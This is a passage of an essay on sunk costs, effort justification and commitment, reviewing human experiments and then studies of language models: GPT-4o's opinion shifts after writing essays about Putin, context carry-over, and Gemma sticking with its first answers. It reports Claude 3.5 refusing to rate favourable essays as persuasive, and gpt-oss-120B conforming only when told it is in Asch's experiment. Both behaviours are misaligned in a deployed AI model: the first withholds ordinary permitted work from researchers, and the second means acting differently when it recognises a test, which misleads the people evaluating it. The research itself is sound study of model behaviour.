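The psychologist Thomas Zentall explains this as a contrast effect. Pecking many times is unpleasant, so the bird feels worse before the food arrives and the food improves its state more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one peck leaves a pigeon at −1, twenty pecks leave it at −5, and food brings it to 10. The improvement is 11 after one peck and 15 after twenty. If the bird values a signal according to the improvement that came with it, it will prefer the signal that followed more work. It doesn't have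 to justify anything or see itself as sensible. On this account, an unpleasant wait should have the same effect as pecking.

Other laboratories have failed to replicate the preference in pigeons, and results from rats are mixed. In a 1964 study, rats that had pulled harder on a weight ran faster to their food, but the exertion may just have left them more aroused. In a 2001 study, rats that received one food after a lot of work and another after a little showed no preference between them.

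Friedrich and Zentall suggested that contrast might also explain effort justification in people. That explanation would fit the civil servant's case if her month on the report was miserable and the finished copy came as a relief. But Gerard and Mathewson's shock experiment counts against it, because pain raised ratings only among people who saw the pain as a requirement for joining the club.

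## Carrying on because of past investment: studies and arguments

Since the 1970s, management researchers have studied how people decide whether to continue a project, a decision nobody faced in the experiments with boxes, initiations and photographs. They use the term escalation of commitment for putting more into a failing course of action because one chose or invested in it earlier. These studies mostly measure dollars or hours, so they capture persistence rather than commitment in Bratman's sense. Economists call an expense that can no longer be recovered a sunk cost, and their textbooks advise people to ignore it.

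### Staw's investment task

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), the management scholar Barry Staw had 240 business students play the financial officer of a company in decline. The company could put an extra $10 million into research at one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Half the students picked the division and briefly justified their choice in writing. The other half read that somebody else had picked it. All then saw the results for the next five years. In half the cases the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and in the rest the results were reversed. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the divisions. Researchers have since given the same task to a language model.

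| Average given to the earlier choice, in millions | It had done well | It had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $9.18 | $13.07 |
| Someone else had chosen it | $8.35 | $9.43 |

Students who had made the first decision gave the failing division $3.64 million more than students who hadn't. Giving it $13 million isn't foolish in itself, since a failing division may need money more than a healthy one, but its need was the same whoever had made the first decision. Staw concluded that the students who had made that decision were trying to justify it.

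Chen and Risen's objection applies here too. Students who picked Consumer Products presumably thought it the better investment, while some of those who inherited the decision would have picked the other division. This would raise allocations to the chosen division even if nobody was justifying a past choice. But it should also raise them after good results, where the gap between the two groups was only $0.83 million, so prior opinions probably don't explain everything.

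Some attempts to repeat Staw's result have found escalation and others have not. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used only the condition in which people had chosen a division that then did badly, and saw no escalation. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the task with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than Staw had, and found no escalation, as people gave more to the division that was doing better.

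Białek and colleagues left out the written justification because they thought it would mix up responsibility with the effects of thinking harder about the choice. That is reasonable, but if Staw's students escalated because they had just argued for their choice on paper, as the essay writers did, the replication removed the cause. FORRT's replication database also lists a 2022 replication of *Knee-deep in the big muddy* with mixed results, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Having made the decision may have a real effect, but $3.64 million is probably an overestimate. Since the students did none of the research they were funding, the task can't measure the effect of labor.

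### Theater tickets and a nearly finished plane

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly assigned the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater to pay the full $15, $2 less, or $7 less. The researchers excluded six who had come as couples and counted the tickets the others used.

| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
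|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Everyone had asked for a ticket before hearing the price, so the full-price group can't have gone more often just because keen theatergoers pay more. The evidence is thin, though, because that group's lead in the first half of the season was significant only on one-tailed tests, and price had no significant effect over the whole season. A $7 discount also lowered attendance no more than a $2 discount, which is odd if people were trying to get their money's worth. Perhaps any discount made the plays seem less worth seeing.

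The effects in the questionnaires were much larger. Students imagined running an airline company that had finished 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect, when a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% to finish. Only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million to start such a plane from scratch, and another 10 of 60 would do so when the new plane cost $10 million. When the company was somebody else's, 37 of 58 still favored finishing. Much of the effect therefore didn't depend on students imagining that they had made the investment themselves.

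But the students who wanted to finish could get a $10 million plane by spending only $1 million more. Nobody in the comparison groups had that offer, so the study can't separate the effect of the money already spent from the effect of having little work left. Conlon and Garland varied the two independently in 1993 and found that people responded mainly to how complete the project was.

Arkes and Blumer thought people continue because stopping would look wasteful. In one of their stories, a person has cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and can eat only one. Most students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only two chose the $3 one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies from Arkes's later work on avoiding waste and replicated the results of two.

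They also used prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. As an invented illustration, let a loss of x hurt by √x, let sitting through a blizzard count as a loss of 4, and let watching a football game be worth 2. Someone with a free ticket is indifferent, because 2 − √4 = 0. For someone who paid $12:

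going = 2 − √(12 + 4) = −2

staying home = −√12 ≈ −3.5

So the person who paid goes out into the snow. This accounts for the behavior but, as Arkes and Blumer noted, does not explain why a certain loss is so unpleasant.

They doubted that the older theories add much. Dissonance theory predicts that people come to like what they have suffered for, but investors rarely grow fond of a failing investment. They also doubted the explanation self-perception theory would suggest, that people keep investing because they have concluded they are the sort of person who does. Still, students who had already "spent" the money were somewhat more optimistic, putting the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those who hadn't. The researchers couldn't tell whether this optimism led to the decision to continue or followed from it.

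### High draft picks in basketball

Staw and Hoang (1995) looked for sunk-cost effects in the National Basketball Association, where teams take turns picking new players. Early picks are scarce and cost more in salary. The study followed 241 players drafted between 1980 and 1986. After adjusting for performance, injuries, trades and position, it found that teams gave earlier picks more playing time and kept them longer. Over their second season, players spent about 23 fewer minutes on court for each place later they were drafted.

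The basketball evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, partly because field data like these can't separate the effect of sunk costs from that of what teams know or expect. A team drafts a player early because its scouts think he will become very good, and they may still have reason to think so after a poor season. The team may also keep playing him because he sells tickets or because his backup is worse. Camerer and Weber (1999) studied later players, accounting for experts' rankings before the draft and the quality of each player's backup, and found a smaller effect. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2015) compared players on either side of cutoffs in the draft and found little evidence that higher draft status led to more playing time.

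### Effort already spent

Money already spent may not affect people's decisions the way past labor does. Soman found in 2001 that people were influenced less by time they had already spent than by money they had already spent, according to *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Another study reported that people stuck with a product if choosing it had taken more mental work, but a series of direct replications failed to reproduce the result.

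In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) had 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online do mental arithmetic to advance small "projects", each with a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success. Some projects ended after one problem. Others required a second, and people could quit at that point. People were more willing to do a problem if they had already done one for the same project. They were also more willing to do a hard second problem if the first had been hard rather than easy.

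The first of these results has a simple alternative explanation. Two thirds of the projects required a second problem, so people deciding whether to start a project had to expect more work later, whereas the second problem was always the last. The comparison between hard and easy first problems avoids this difficulty. But people reached the second decision only if they had accepted the first problem, and someone who has just accepted a hard problem may be in a more willing mood. Having a computer assign the first problem without asking would remove that doubt.

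In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more after making an effort even when stopping would have wasted nothing. They also persisted more when a partner had made the effort, so the effect may not depend on having done the work oneself.

### The argument for ignoring sunk costs

Suppose the ministry has spent $60,000 on the civil servant's flood report. Finishing it would cost another $20,000, counting whatever else that money could have bought, and the finished report would be worth $15,000. The totals are:

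finish: 15,000 − 20,000 − 60,000 = −65,000

stop: −60,000

The ministry should stop. The $60,000 appears in both totals, so it can't affect which one is larger. With a benefit B, a remaining cost C and a sunk cost S, finishing is better when

B − C − S > −S, which is the same as B > C

S drops out whether it is six dollars or six million.

The rule can also favor continuing a project that loses money overall. If the finished report were worth $30,000, finishing it would mean a total loss of $50,000, compared with $60,000 for quitting. People can also make the mistake of quitting too soon. In Heath's 1995 experiments, people were reluctant to continue once a project's total cost exceeded its value, even when quitting would probably lose more.

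Past work still matters to the decision to continue if it changes the benefit of finishing or the effort still required. A civil servant who has finished three chapters of a report has less left to write. She has also gained skill, so chapter six will probably go faster than chapter three did, although skill that would help equally with the next report is no reason to finish this one. The work may also have shown her that the report is better or worse than she expected, which changes her estimate of the benefit.

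People who have forgotten why they spent money on a project can still learn something from how much they spent. In an experiment that the economist Sandeep Baliga described to Quartz, players with limited memory inferred from a high starting cost that the project must have been valuable, and kept paying. An agent that knows its earlier sessions only through a log could likewise infer a project's value from the amount of work recorded, but this would be a poor inference if the log showed that most of the work went into failed attempts.

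Reputation can count as a benefit. If colleagues trust people who finish things, the civil servant loses some of that trust by dropping the report. This depends on what others know. In the experiments on partners' effort, people persisted more when they believed their partner could see their decisions.

### Redeeming past efforts

To test whether labor itself gives a reason to finish, we have to hold all of this fixed. Suppose a colleague with the same skills and knowledge takes over the draft, sees that B is slightly less than C, and rightly decides to drop it. Does the civil servant have a reason to finish that the colleague lacks?

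In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), Thomas Kelly gives one possible reason for carrying on. Nobody can change the past, but what people do now can determine whether past efforts achieved anything. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of people who made significant sacrifices for a valuable goal. Someone may reasonably want their sacrifices to contribute to that goal instead of being in vain, and sometimes that person's own choice decides whether they do. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) points out that Kelly is mainly defending actions that people usually describe as giving weight to sunk costs, more than giving weight to sunk costs as such.

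In *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs*, Callahan (2013) quotes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A couple who have spent a lifetime building a family restaurant refuse to sell it to a chain, because selling would make their life story one of "successful sell-outs".

Kelly's reason for continuing is awkward because it grows stronger as a project fails. If one wasted month gives the civil servant something to redeem, a second gives her more. During the Vietnam War, some people argued that ending it before victory would waste the lives already lost, and every further death strengthened that argument. Kelly can reply that redemption is only one consideration and that future losses may outweigh it. That seems right, but it leaves unclear how much redemption should count, and someone in a failing project is badly placed to judge. Kelly's argument works best when little work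 remains and the goal is still worth reaching.

It also isn't specific to the person who did the work. The colleague, like the civil servant herself, could want her month of work not to have been in vain.

### Keeping up appearances

In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody (2020) starts by asking why people feel drawn to honor some sunk costs and not others. Someone who bought a $100 opera ticket feels she ought to go, even if she would now rather stay home. If a clerk had mistakenly given her the ticket instead of a $100 bill, she would have lost the same amount but felt no such pressure. Similarly, people who rent a raincoat for a camping trip don't wear it in the sun to get some use out of it.

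He explains the difference with what he calls diachronic misfortune, which a person suffers when their series of choices leads to an outcome they consider worse than one they could have reached by choosing differently. If she buys the opera ticket and stays home, the misfortune is obvious. Going to the opera hides it because nobody can see that she didn't feel like going, but wearing the raincoat doesn't hide it because everyone can see that it's sunny.

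Doody then argues that wanting to hide such misfortunes is reasonable. People depend on cooperation and prefer teammates who seem predictable and competent. Over time they have come to want a flattering and believable life story for its own sake, much as they like sweetness itself and not just the calories. Someone with this desire can reasonably act on it unless something else matters more.

One might object that the reason to go is then the story, not the sunk cost. If unused opera tickets exploded, people would have an excellent reason to go, but it wouldn't be the $100. Doody replies that the connection is much closer in his case, because having spent the money makes staying home embarrassing. He adds that hardly anyone honors sunk costs if that means acting on the bare fact of a past expense.

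This may explain the behavior well, but it is less convincing as a defense. The fact that a desire helped people cooperate doesn't show that one should act on it in a particular case. People often do well to resist a taste for sweetness, for example. The desire at issue here is also a wish to conceal something, sometimes from oneself. The ministry would be better off knowing that the civil servant no longer believes in the report. And if what matters is how her story looks, a convincing false record of a month's work would give her the same reason to continue as a real month of work.

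### Projects and acts of will

In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons* (2004), Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a project of one's own partly means seeing it as giving one reasons to act that other people's equally good projects don't. A novelist who saw no more reason to finish her own book than a stranger's would hardly count as valuing it as her project. On this view, the civil servant may have a reason that her colleague lacks, if the report is worthwhile and she has made it her own.

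Scheffler's argument depends on her valuing the report. If she spent the month on it only because her manager told her to, the argument gives her no special reason to continue, however many hours she put in. If she did come to value it, the experiments suggest that this may have come from self-persuasion or pride in a finished chapter, and she can still ask whether that was a good basis. Seeing oneself as having a reason is also different from having one. Scheffler thinks we should generally trust that we have the reasons we see ourselves as having, since otherwise valuing anything personally would be a mistake. That is plausible for friendships and a life's work, but less so for a report she was assigned in January.

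In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Ruth Chang argues that people can create reasons by committing themselves. Someone choosing between two careers may find that the reasons for each don't settle the matter. By committing to one, she makes its merits count for more in her own case. Chang limits this power to cases where the other reasons don't settle the choice, so committing to a plainly worse option can't make it rational.

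One objection is that a reason created at will could be canceled at will. If on Monday the civil servant can give herself a reason to finish, and on Tuesday she can withdraw it, the reason hardly binds her. Chang can answer that withdrawing a commitment is itself an act, and that the reason is real as long as the commitment stands. But this doesn't explain what is wrong with withdrawing it whenever the work gets tedious. The reason also comes from an act of will rather than from the labor, since a person can commit herself before doing any work, or work for a year without committing herself.

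### Predicting that one will continue and deciding to continue

Suppose that in March the manager asks the civil servant whether she will finish the report. She could note from her record that she has worked on it every week and has never dropped an assignment, and conclude that she very probably will. Or she could consider whether the report is worth finishing, and decide. She might say "Yes, I'll finish it" in either case.

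Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), calls the first way of answering theoretical and the second deliberative. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution as a fact about his psychology, he can only ask how often such resolutions have lasted, and his record is discouraging. But whether he stops is up to him, and studying the strength of his resolution can't replace deciding again not to play, for the same reasons that he first resolved to stop.

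A decision also limits what else one can plan. On Bratman's account, if the civil servant intends to finish, she turns down assignments that would prevent her from finishing. If she only predicts that she will finish, she can consider that a pity and ask her manager to move her to another job, which she couldn't coherently do while intending to finish.

Predictions and intentions also fail differently. If she predicted that she would finish and didn't, she was mistaken about herself. If she intended to finish but neglected to, her belief may have been sensible, and the fault is in what she did.

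Some philosophers think the difference is smaller than this. J. David Velleman has argued that an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do, one that helps make itself true. Even on his view, the civil servant doesn't need past evidence to form the intention. On the day she received the report, she could have decided to finish it.

Self-perception theory therefore explains at most how someone comes to believe that she is committed. She may be right, but a 95% probability that she will finish isn't a commitment, and neither is the sentence "I'm committed to this report" if she wrote it only because her diary suggested it. If she then learned that the diary was a forgery, her prediction would lose its support. She would also have to reconsider a decision to finish if she had made it because of the month she thought she had spent, but not if she had made it because towns need protection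 from floods.

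## Language models that write an essay and then rate its subject

In the 39-laboratory replication, students who spent a few minutes arguing for higher tuition fees ended up slightly less opposed to them, whether or not they felt free to refuse. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of experiment on GPT-4o, using essays about Vladimir Putin. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved towards the view it had argued in its essay, and moved further when the researchers had told it that it could choose which side to argue.

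The experimenters measured the shift in GPT-4o's opinion of its essay's subject. They did not ask it how good the essay was or give it a chance to continue writing.

### Essays for and against Putin

In October 2024, the researchers held 150 conversations with GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website with memory turned off. In 100 of them, the first message explained that they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted an essay of about 600 words presenting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. The message said GPT-4o could "freely choose" which kind to write, but that they already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. They asked for favorable essays in 50 of these conversations and hostile ones in the other 50. In the remaining 50 conversations, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve. GPT-4o rarely refused to cooperate, and when it did, the researchers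 discarded the conversation and started again.

In the next message, the researchers told GPT-4o that it would now do an unrelated task, that it should not base its answers on the previous one, and that it should give its "true perceptions" of Putin. GPT-4o then rated him from 1 to 7 on his leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so the context window held the essay but not the answers to the other questions.

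They combined the four answers into one score and rescaled it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all conversations. The mean score was 1.04 after a favorable essay, 0.00 after a neutral one and −1.03 after a hostile one. The effect size (d) relative to the neutral essay was 2.16 for the favorable essay and 1.80 for the hostile one.

According to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favorable essay than after choosing to write a hostile one. If the favorable essay accounts for about half of that gap, it moved the rating by roughly an eighth of the length of the scale. Arguing for higher fees moved the students by about half a point on a nine-point scale, or a little under 6% of its length. On that assumption, GPT-4o moved about twice as far as the students did. Its d was about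 eight times the students' d of 0.26 for arguing in favor of fees, mainly because repeated runs of one model differ less than students do.

### Adding an apparent choice

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half of them used the same messages as before. In the other half, the researchers told GPT-4o that it "must" write a particular essay and added a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The January 2025 preprint gives these average scores, from which one can work out the shifts:

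| | Ordered to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| After a favorable essay | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| After a neutral essay | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| After a hostile essay | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Shift due to the favorable essay | 0.946 | 1.236 |
| Shift due to the hostile essay | −0.813 | −1.086 |

The share of the shift that depended on the offer of a choice is

favorable: (1.236 − 0.946) / 1.236 ≈ 0.23

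hostile: (1.086 − 0.813) / 1.086 ≈ 0.25

About three quarters of the shift occurred even when GPT-4o was following an order, and offering it a choice added the rest. Both effects were statistically significant.

The result for hostile essays is the less secure of the two. Of the extra 0.273, only 0.168 came from lower ratings after hostile essays. The other 0.105 came from higher ratings after neutral essays, when GPT-4o chose what type of essay to write about the normal distribution. That rise could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on the scoring, because GPT-4o's words and numbers sometimes disagreed. It might describe Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5. The researchers hadn't foreseen this and decided afterwards to average the two. With the numbers alone, the direct difference in ratings between chosen and ordered hostile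 essays just misses significance (p = 0.07). Lehr and colleagues think that offering a choice slightly raised all the ratings of Putin, which would hide part of the drop after hostile essays.

In their first pilot study, GPT-4o's average leadership rating after a favorable essay was 5.24 when it was told which essay to write and 5.14 when it had a choice. After a hostile essay, the averages were 2.88 and 2.10. Choice therefore mattered only for hostile essays, whereas in the main study it made a larger difference to ratings after favorable ones. The researchers describe 12 pilots, most of which supported the choice effect. A few did so less clearly, particularly those with weaker wording.

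With 150 conversations per condition, the same messages would very likely produce the same result in GPT-4o again. But the main study used only one wording for the choice and one for the order, so it doesn't show that other ways of offering a choice would have the same effect.

### Were the chosen essays better?

GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, and better arguments might have shifted its ratings of Putin more. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, rate all 600 essays about Putin. Claude judged how favorable each essay was, what its author seemed to think of Putin, how clear it was, and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find it. The researchers had meant to ask about persuasiveness, but Claude consistently refused to rate the favorable essays as persuasive.

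When GPT-4o had a choice, its favorable essays were slightly more favorable (6.41 out of 7, against 6.28 without a choice) and its hostile essays were slightly less hostile (1.14, against 1.04). The later ratings of Putin in the hostile condition were nevertheless more hostile, although the milder essays should have made them less so. Offering a choice had widened the gap between the favorable and hostile conditions by 0.563, and adjusting for Claude's four ratings reduced this only to 0.528.

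Overall quality therefore probably doesn't explain the choice effect. This check is rather coarse, though, because Claude gave nearly every essay close to 7 for clarity, and scores that vary so little can't account for much. Two essays with the same scores can also make quite different claims, for instance about the Russian economy. A researcher could settle this by swapping the essays, so that those GPT-4o was ordered to write follow the message offering a choice, and vice versa. If the extra shift still occurred after the message offering a choice, the essays could not have caused it.

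### The same essay from the user

Lehr and colleagues accept that context carry-over may be why the ratings moved even when GPT-4o had no choice.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) tested this explanation in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, an August letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study in May. They repeated the first study three times, adding conversations in which the user's message supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. They ran the study once through the chat website, once through the programming interface, and once with the whole exchange in a single block of text, where tags marked who had written each part. The ratings moved towards the essay in every condition.

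So an essay can change the model's ratings even if the model didn't write it. This removes the main reason for interpreting the first study's result as dissonance, since a person who reads someone else's essay has done nothing that conflicts with their views.

Cummins and colleagues also argue that the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, but their experiment is weaker evidence for this claim. The model's input includes a label on each turn, and an effect that appears under both labels could still be larger under one. To show that authorship makes no difference, one would have to compare the two shifts and find them nearly equal in size.

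Carry-over also affects newer models. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models 51 political survey questions before and after the models read long texts written by political and historical figures, not by the models themselves. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Some answers might have changed if the researchers had asked twice with no reading in between, but for conservative texts the shifts generally grew as the models read more, which random variation wouldn't explain. The models also changed some choices in tasks where each option implied a political stance.

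If the agent working on the flood report has just drafted a chapter praising flood barriers, it may rate barriers more highly for the same reason. Reading a colleague's chapter in the same file could have a similar effect. A new session that hasn't opened the file wouldn't be influenced by either chapter.

### What the offer of a choice might do

The letter does not explain the choice effect. Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, in which every request for an essay about Putin offered a choice, so they couldn't test whether ordering the model to write the essay would have produced a smaller shift.

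Lehr and colleagues base most of their case on this effect of choice because, they argue, carry-over should not depend on whether the model chose the essay or was told to write it. They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human self, meaning that it behaves as if it processes information in relation to itself. They do not claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort, and they describe its behavior as a kind of mimicry.

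The first step of that argument is doubtful, because the offer of a choice is also text in the context window. Cummins and colleagues point out that everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context, and that small changes in wording can greatly change its output. But that doesn't explain why this particular wording made the ratings more extreme in both directions.

Bem's theory offers one possible reason. His listeners judged another person's attitude, that of a student who had praised a dull task, from the circumstances in which the student praised it. A model that predicts text could do the same with a transcript. A writer who freely picks the favorable essay is more likely to approve of Putin than one who writes it under orders, so a higher rating is a more plausible continuation when the choice was free. The model would have to keep track of the writer's likely opinions,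 but it wouldn't need a self to do so.

The tone of the messages could also matter. The order includes "must" and "I insist", while the offer of a choice is polite and explains why the researchers need one kind of essay. If a request insists on praise for a controversial leader, a model might treat the essay as deliberately one-sided and discount it when giving its own view. Lehr and colleagues matched the length and topic of the essays, but they did not test a polite order or an insistent offer.

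A less likely explanation is that GPT-4o adjusted its ratings to suit the researchers. Someone who orders a positive essay seems more likely to admire Putin than someone who has too many negative ones, so the orders should then have produced the larger shift.

Dissonance in Festinger's sense is also hard to see here, because it requires a belief that conflicts with the essay. In the first pilot, GPT-4o's average rating of Putin's leadership after a neutral essay was 3.98 on a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad, so neither the positive nor the negative essay contradicted a firm opinion. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper would have expected self-perception to explain such a case better in people. The preprint's title referred to "cognitive consistency", which covers both theories, but Lehr and colleagues changed this to "cognitive dissonance" in the published title.

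Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered the letter later in 2025, in *Reply to Cummins et al*. They rejected the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as human, since they had said from the start that it was mimicking dissonance. They also announced new data that they believe "invalidate" the letter's claim about the evidence. Saichandran's online summary doesn't describe the design or results of this new work, so readers can't judge from it how strong the reply is.

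An experiment that varied both authorship and choice could distinguish between several of these explanations. It would place the same essay in either the model's turn or the user's turn, after either an offer of a choice or an order. If only the essay's arguments matter, all four versions should shift the ratings equally. If the model is drawing conclusions from what it appears to have chosen, being offered a choice rather than given an order should make more difference when the essay is in the model's own turn. A fifth version could replace the essay with a note that the model had chosen to write it. Any remaining shift would have to come from the record of the choice, because the arguments would be gone.

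### A human effect that people did not show

Lehr and colleagues regard GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice as humanlike, and they describe the shift it showed under orders as unusual for people. The 39-laboratory replication found nearly the opposite in people. Lehr and colleagues cite a commentary that criticized the replication, but they don't cite the replication itself. Eddie Harmon-Jones, a coauthor of their preprint, wrote one of the critical commentaries, so he at least had reasons to discount the result.

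GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the students described in psychology textbooks than like the students in the replication. It may have learned the textbook result. Its training text probably contained many descriptions of dissonance experiments, most of them written before the replication and reporting that people change their minds more when they feel free to refuse.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark for investigating this kind of explanation. It varies each psychology experiment in two ways. The model's instructions either name the experiment (the named condition) or present the same task as routine (the blind condition). The task is either the textbook version or a version with the same structure and invented content. If an effect appears only when the instructions name the experiment, the model may be producing the result it knows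 the experiment is supposed to show. If the effect appears only with the textbook content, the model may be recalling that particular study.

One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's test of conformity, in which people say which of several lines is as long as another after everyone else in the room has given the same wrong answer. In Bose's version, five scripted participants wrote the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replied. Each condition had 120 trials in which the group was wrong.

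| Model and task | Went along with the group, blind | Went along with the group, named |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, either task | 0% | Under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, either task | Under 1% | Under 1% |

People in experiments like Asch's conform about 37% of the time. The OpenAI model gpt-oss-120B never conformed until the instructions named Asch's experiment, and then it conformed more than twice as often as people do. In some of these replies it gave the correct length before going along with the group, so it had not misjudged the lines.

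Recalling the textbook version seems to matter for one of the Llama models. When Bose named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with invented symbols. The figures for gpt-oss-120B were 96.7% and 85.8%, so what it had learned was not tied to lines. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models made more mistakes on the symbol task even when nobody had given a wrong answer.

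Naming an experiment might also work as an instruction. A model told that it is in a conformity study may respond as if it had been asked to conform. This can't fully explain every effect, since naming a sunk-cost experiment produced no sunk-cost effect. Bose suggests misnaming the experiment, for example by describing the conformity task as a study of something else, but has not yet run that test.

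The messages to GPT-4o never mentioned dissonance, so its choice effect, unlike gpt-oss-120B's conformity, appeared in what Bose would call a blind condition. However, Lehr and colleagues took the offer of a choice from human dissonance experiments, and their first message mentioned experiments and subjects. A model trained on many accounts of such studies might recognize the procedure without its name. PsyAgentBench hasn't tested whether cues like these are enough.

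Putin is an unusual topic for a dissonance experiment, but that doesn't rule out learned behavior. In another of Bose's tests, wording a problem in terms of gains or losses affected gpt-oss-120B only when the instructions named the experiment, and the effect was larger for an invented scenario than for the textbook one. The model could not have been recalling the textbook figure, but it may have learned the general pattern such experiments are supposed to produce.

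A researcher could apply the method to the essays by offering the choice in an unfamiliar way, such as by having the model pick one of two assignment folders. If the extra shift in ratings disappeared, the familiar wording would probably be the cause. The researcher could also tell the model, falsely, that psychologists have found more attitude change under orders than under free choice. If its ratings then matched that description, the model would probably be producing the result it predicted for the study.

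### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the choice comparison on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Lehr's team reported similar results with essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to Putin. In an interview for *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), Lehr named replication and other language models among the open questions.

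Two later papers use "dissonance" in a different sense. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) gave three models hypothetical scenarios and used a fourth model to score how much they contradicted and justified themselves. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Lerman (2026) studied how models including Qwen3.5-9B respond to evidence against a position they have already stated on a health question. Neither paper tested whether writing an essay changes a model's opinion, or whether offering the model a choice increases the change.

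The closest later test comes from simulations by Matyas and colleagues, in which the plain version of Gemma 2 didn't reproduce the classic effects. But the model was playing a character, and none of its experiments compared an essay written by choice with one written under orders.

Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning might restate the researchers' instruction to ignore the essay, which could shrink the shift, or it might identify the experiment and lead the model to produce the expected result. GPT-4o's figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

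## Language models judging their own answers and products

Other researchers have asked models to judge their own output, such as a quiz answer or a piece of code. This is closer to asking the civil servant what grade her report deserves than the essay experiments were, since those never asked GPT-4o how good its essay was. In these experiments, a model can judge the same answer or code differently depending on who appears to have written it.

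### Sticking with a first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) looked for choice-supportive bias in models. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model from 2025, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. One question was whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second message then let the model change its answer. In half the trials the conversation still showed the first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". The second message also gave advice from another, fictitious model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

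Hiding the first answer from the model removes every trace of it, because the model keeps nothing else from the first exchange. Studies of amnesic patients could only approximate this comparison between seeing and not seeing the earlier answer. The comparison also avoids Chen and Risen's objection that a choice reveals an existing preference, since the first answer reveals just as much whether or not the model sees it again.

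Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. When there was no advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed about 12% of hidden ones, judging from the published averages. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

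Some trust in a past answer is reasonable. Someone who finds a sum worked out in her own handwriting may trust it more than a quick attempt in her head. But the increase in Gemma's confidence when it saw its answer was mostly overconfidence. Its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and there was no advice, and seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city.

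Three further experiments tested possible explanations. In the first, the model was asked which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct ones 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. In the second, the cities were invented and the conversation listed all their latitudes. The bias remained, with the model changing its answer 17.2% of the time when the answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden. This is evidence against the idea that the bias arises because text in the context window outweighs knowledge stored in the weights.

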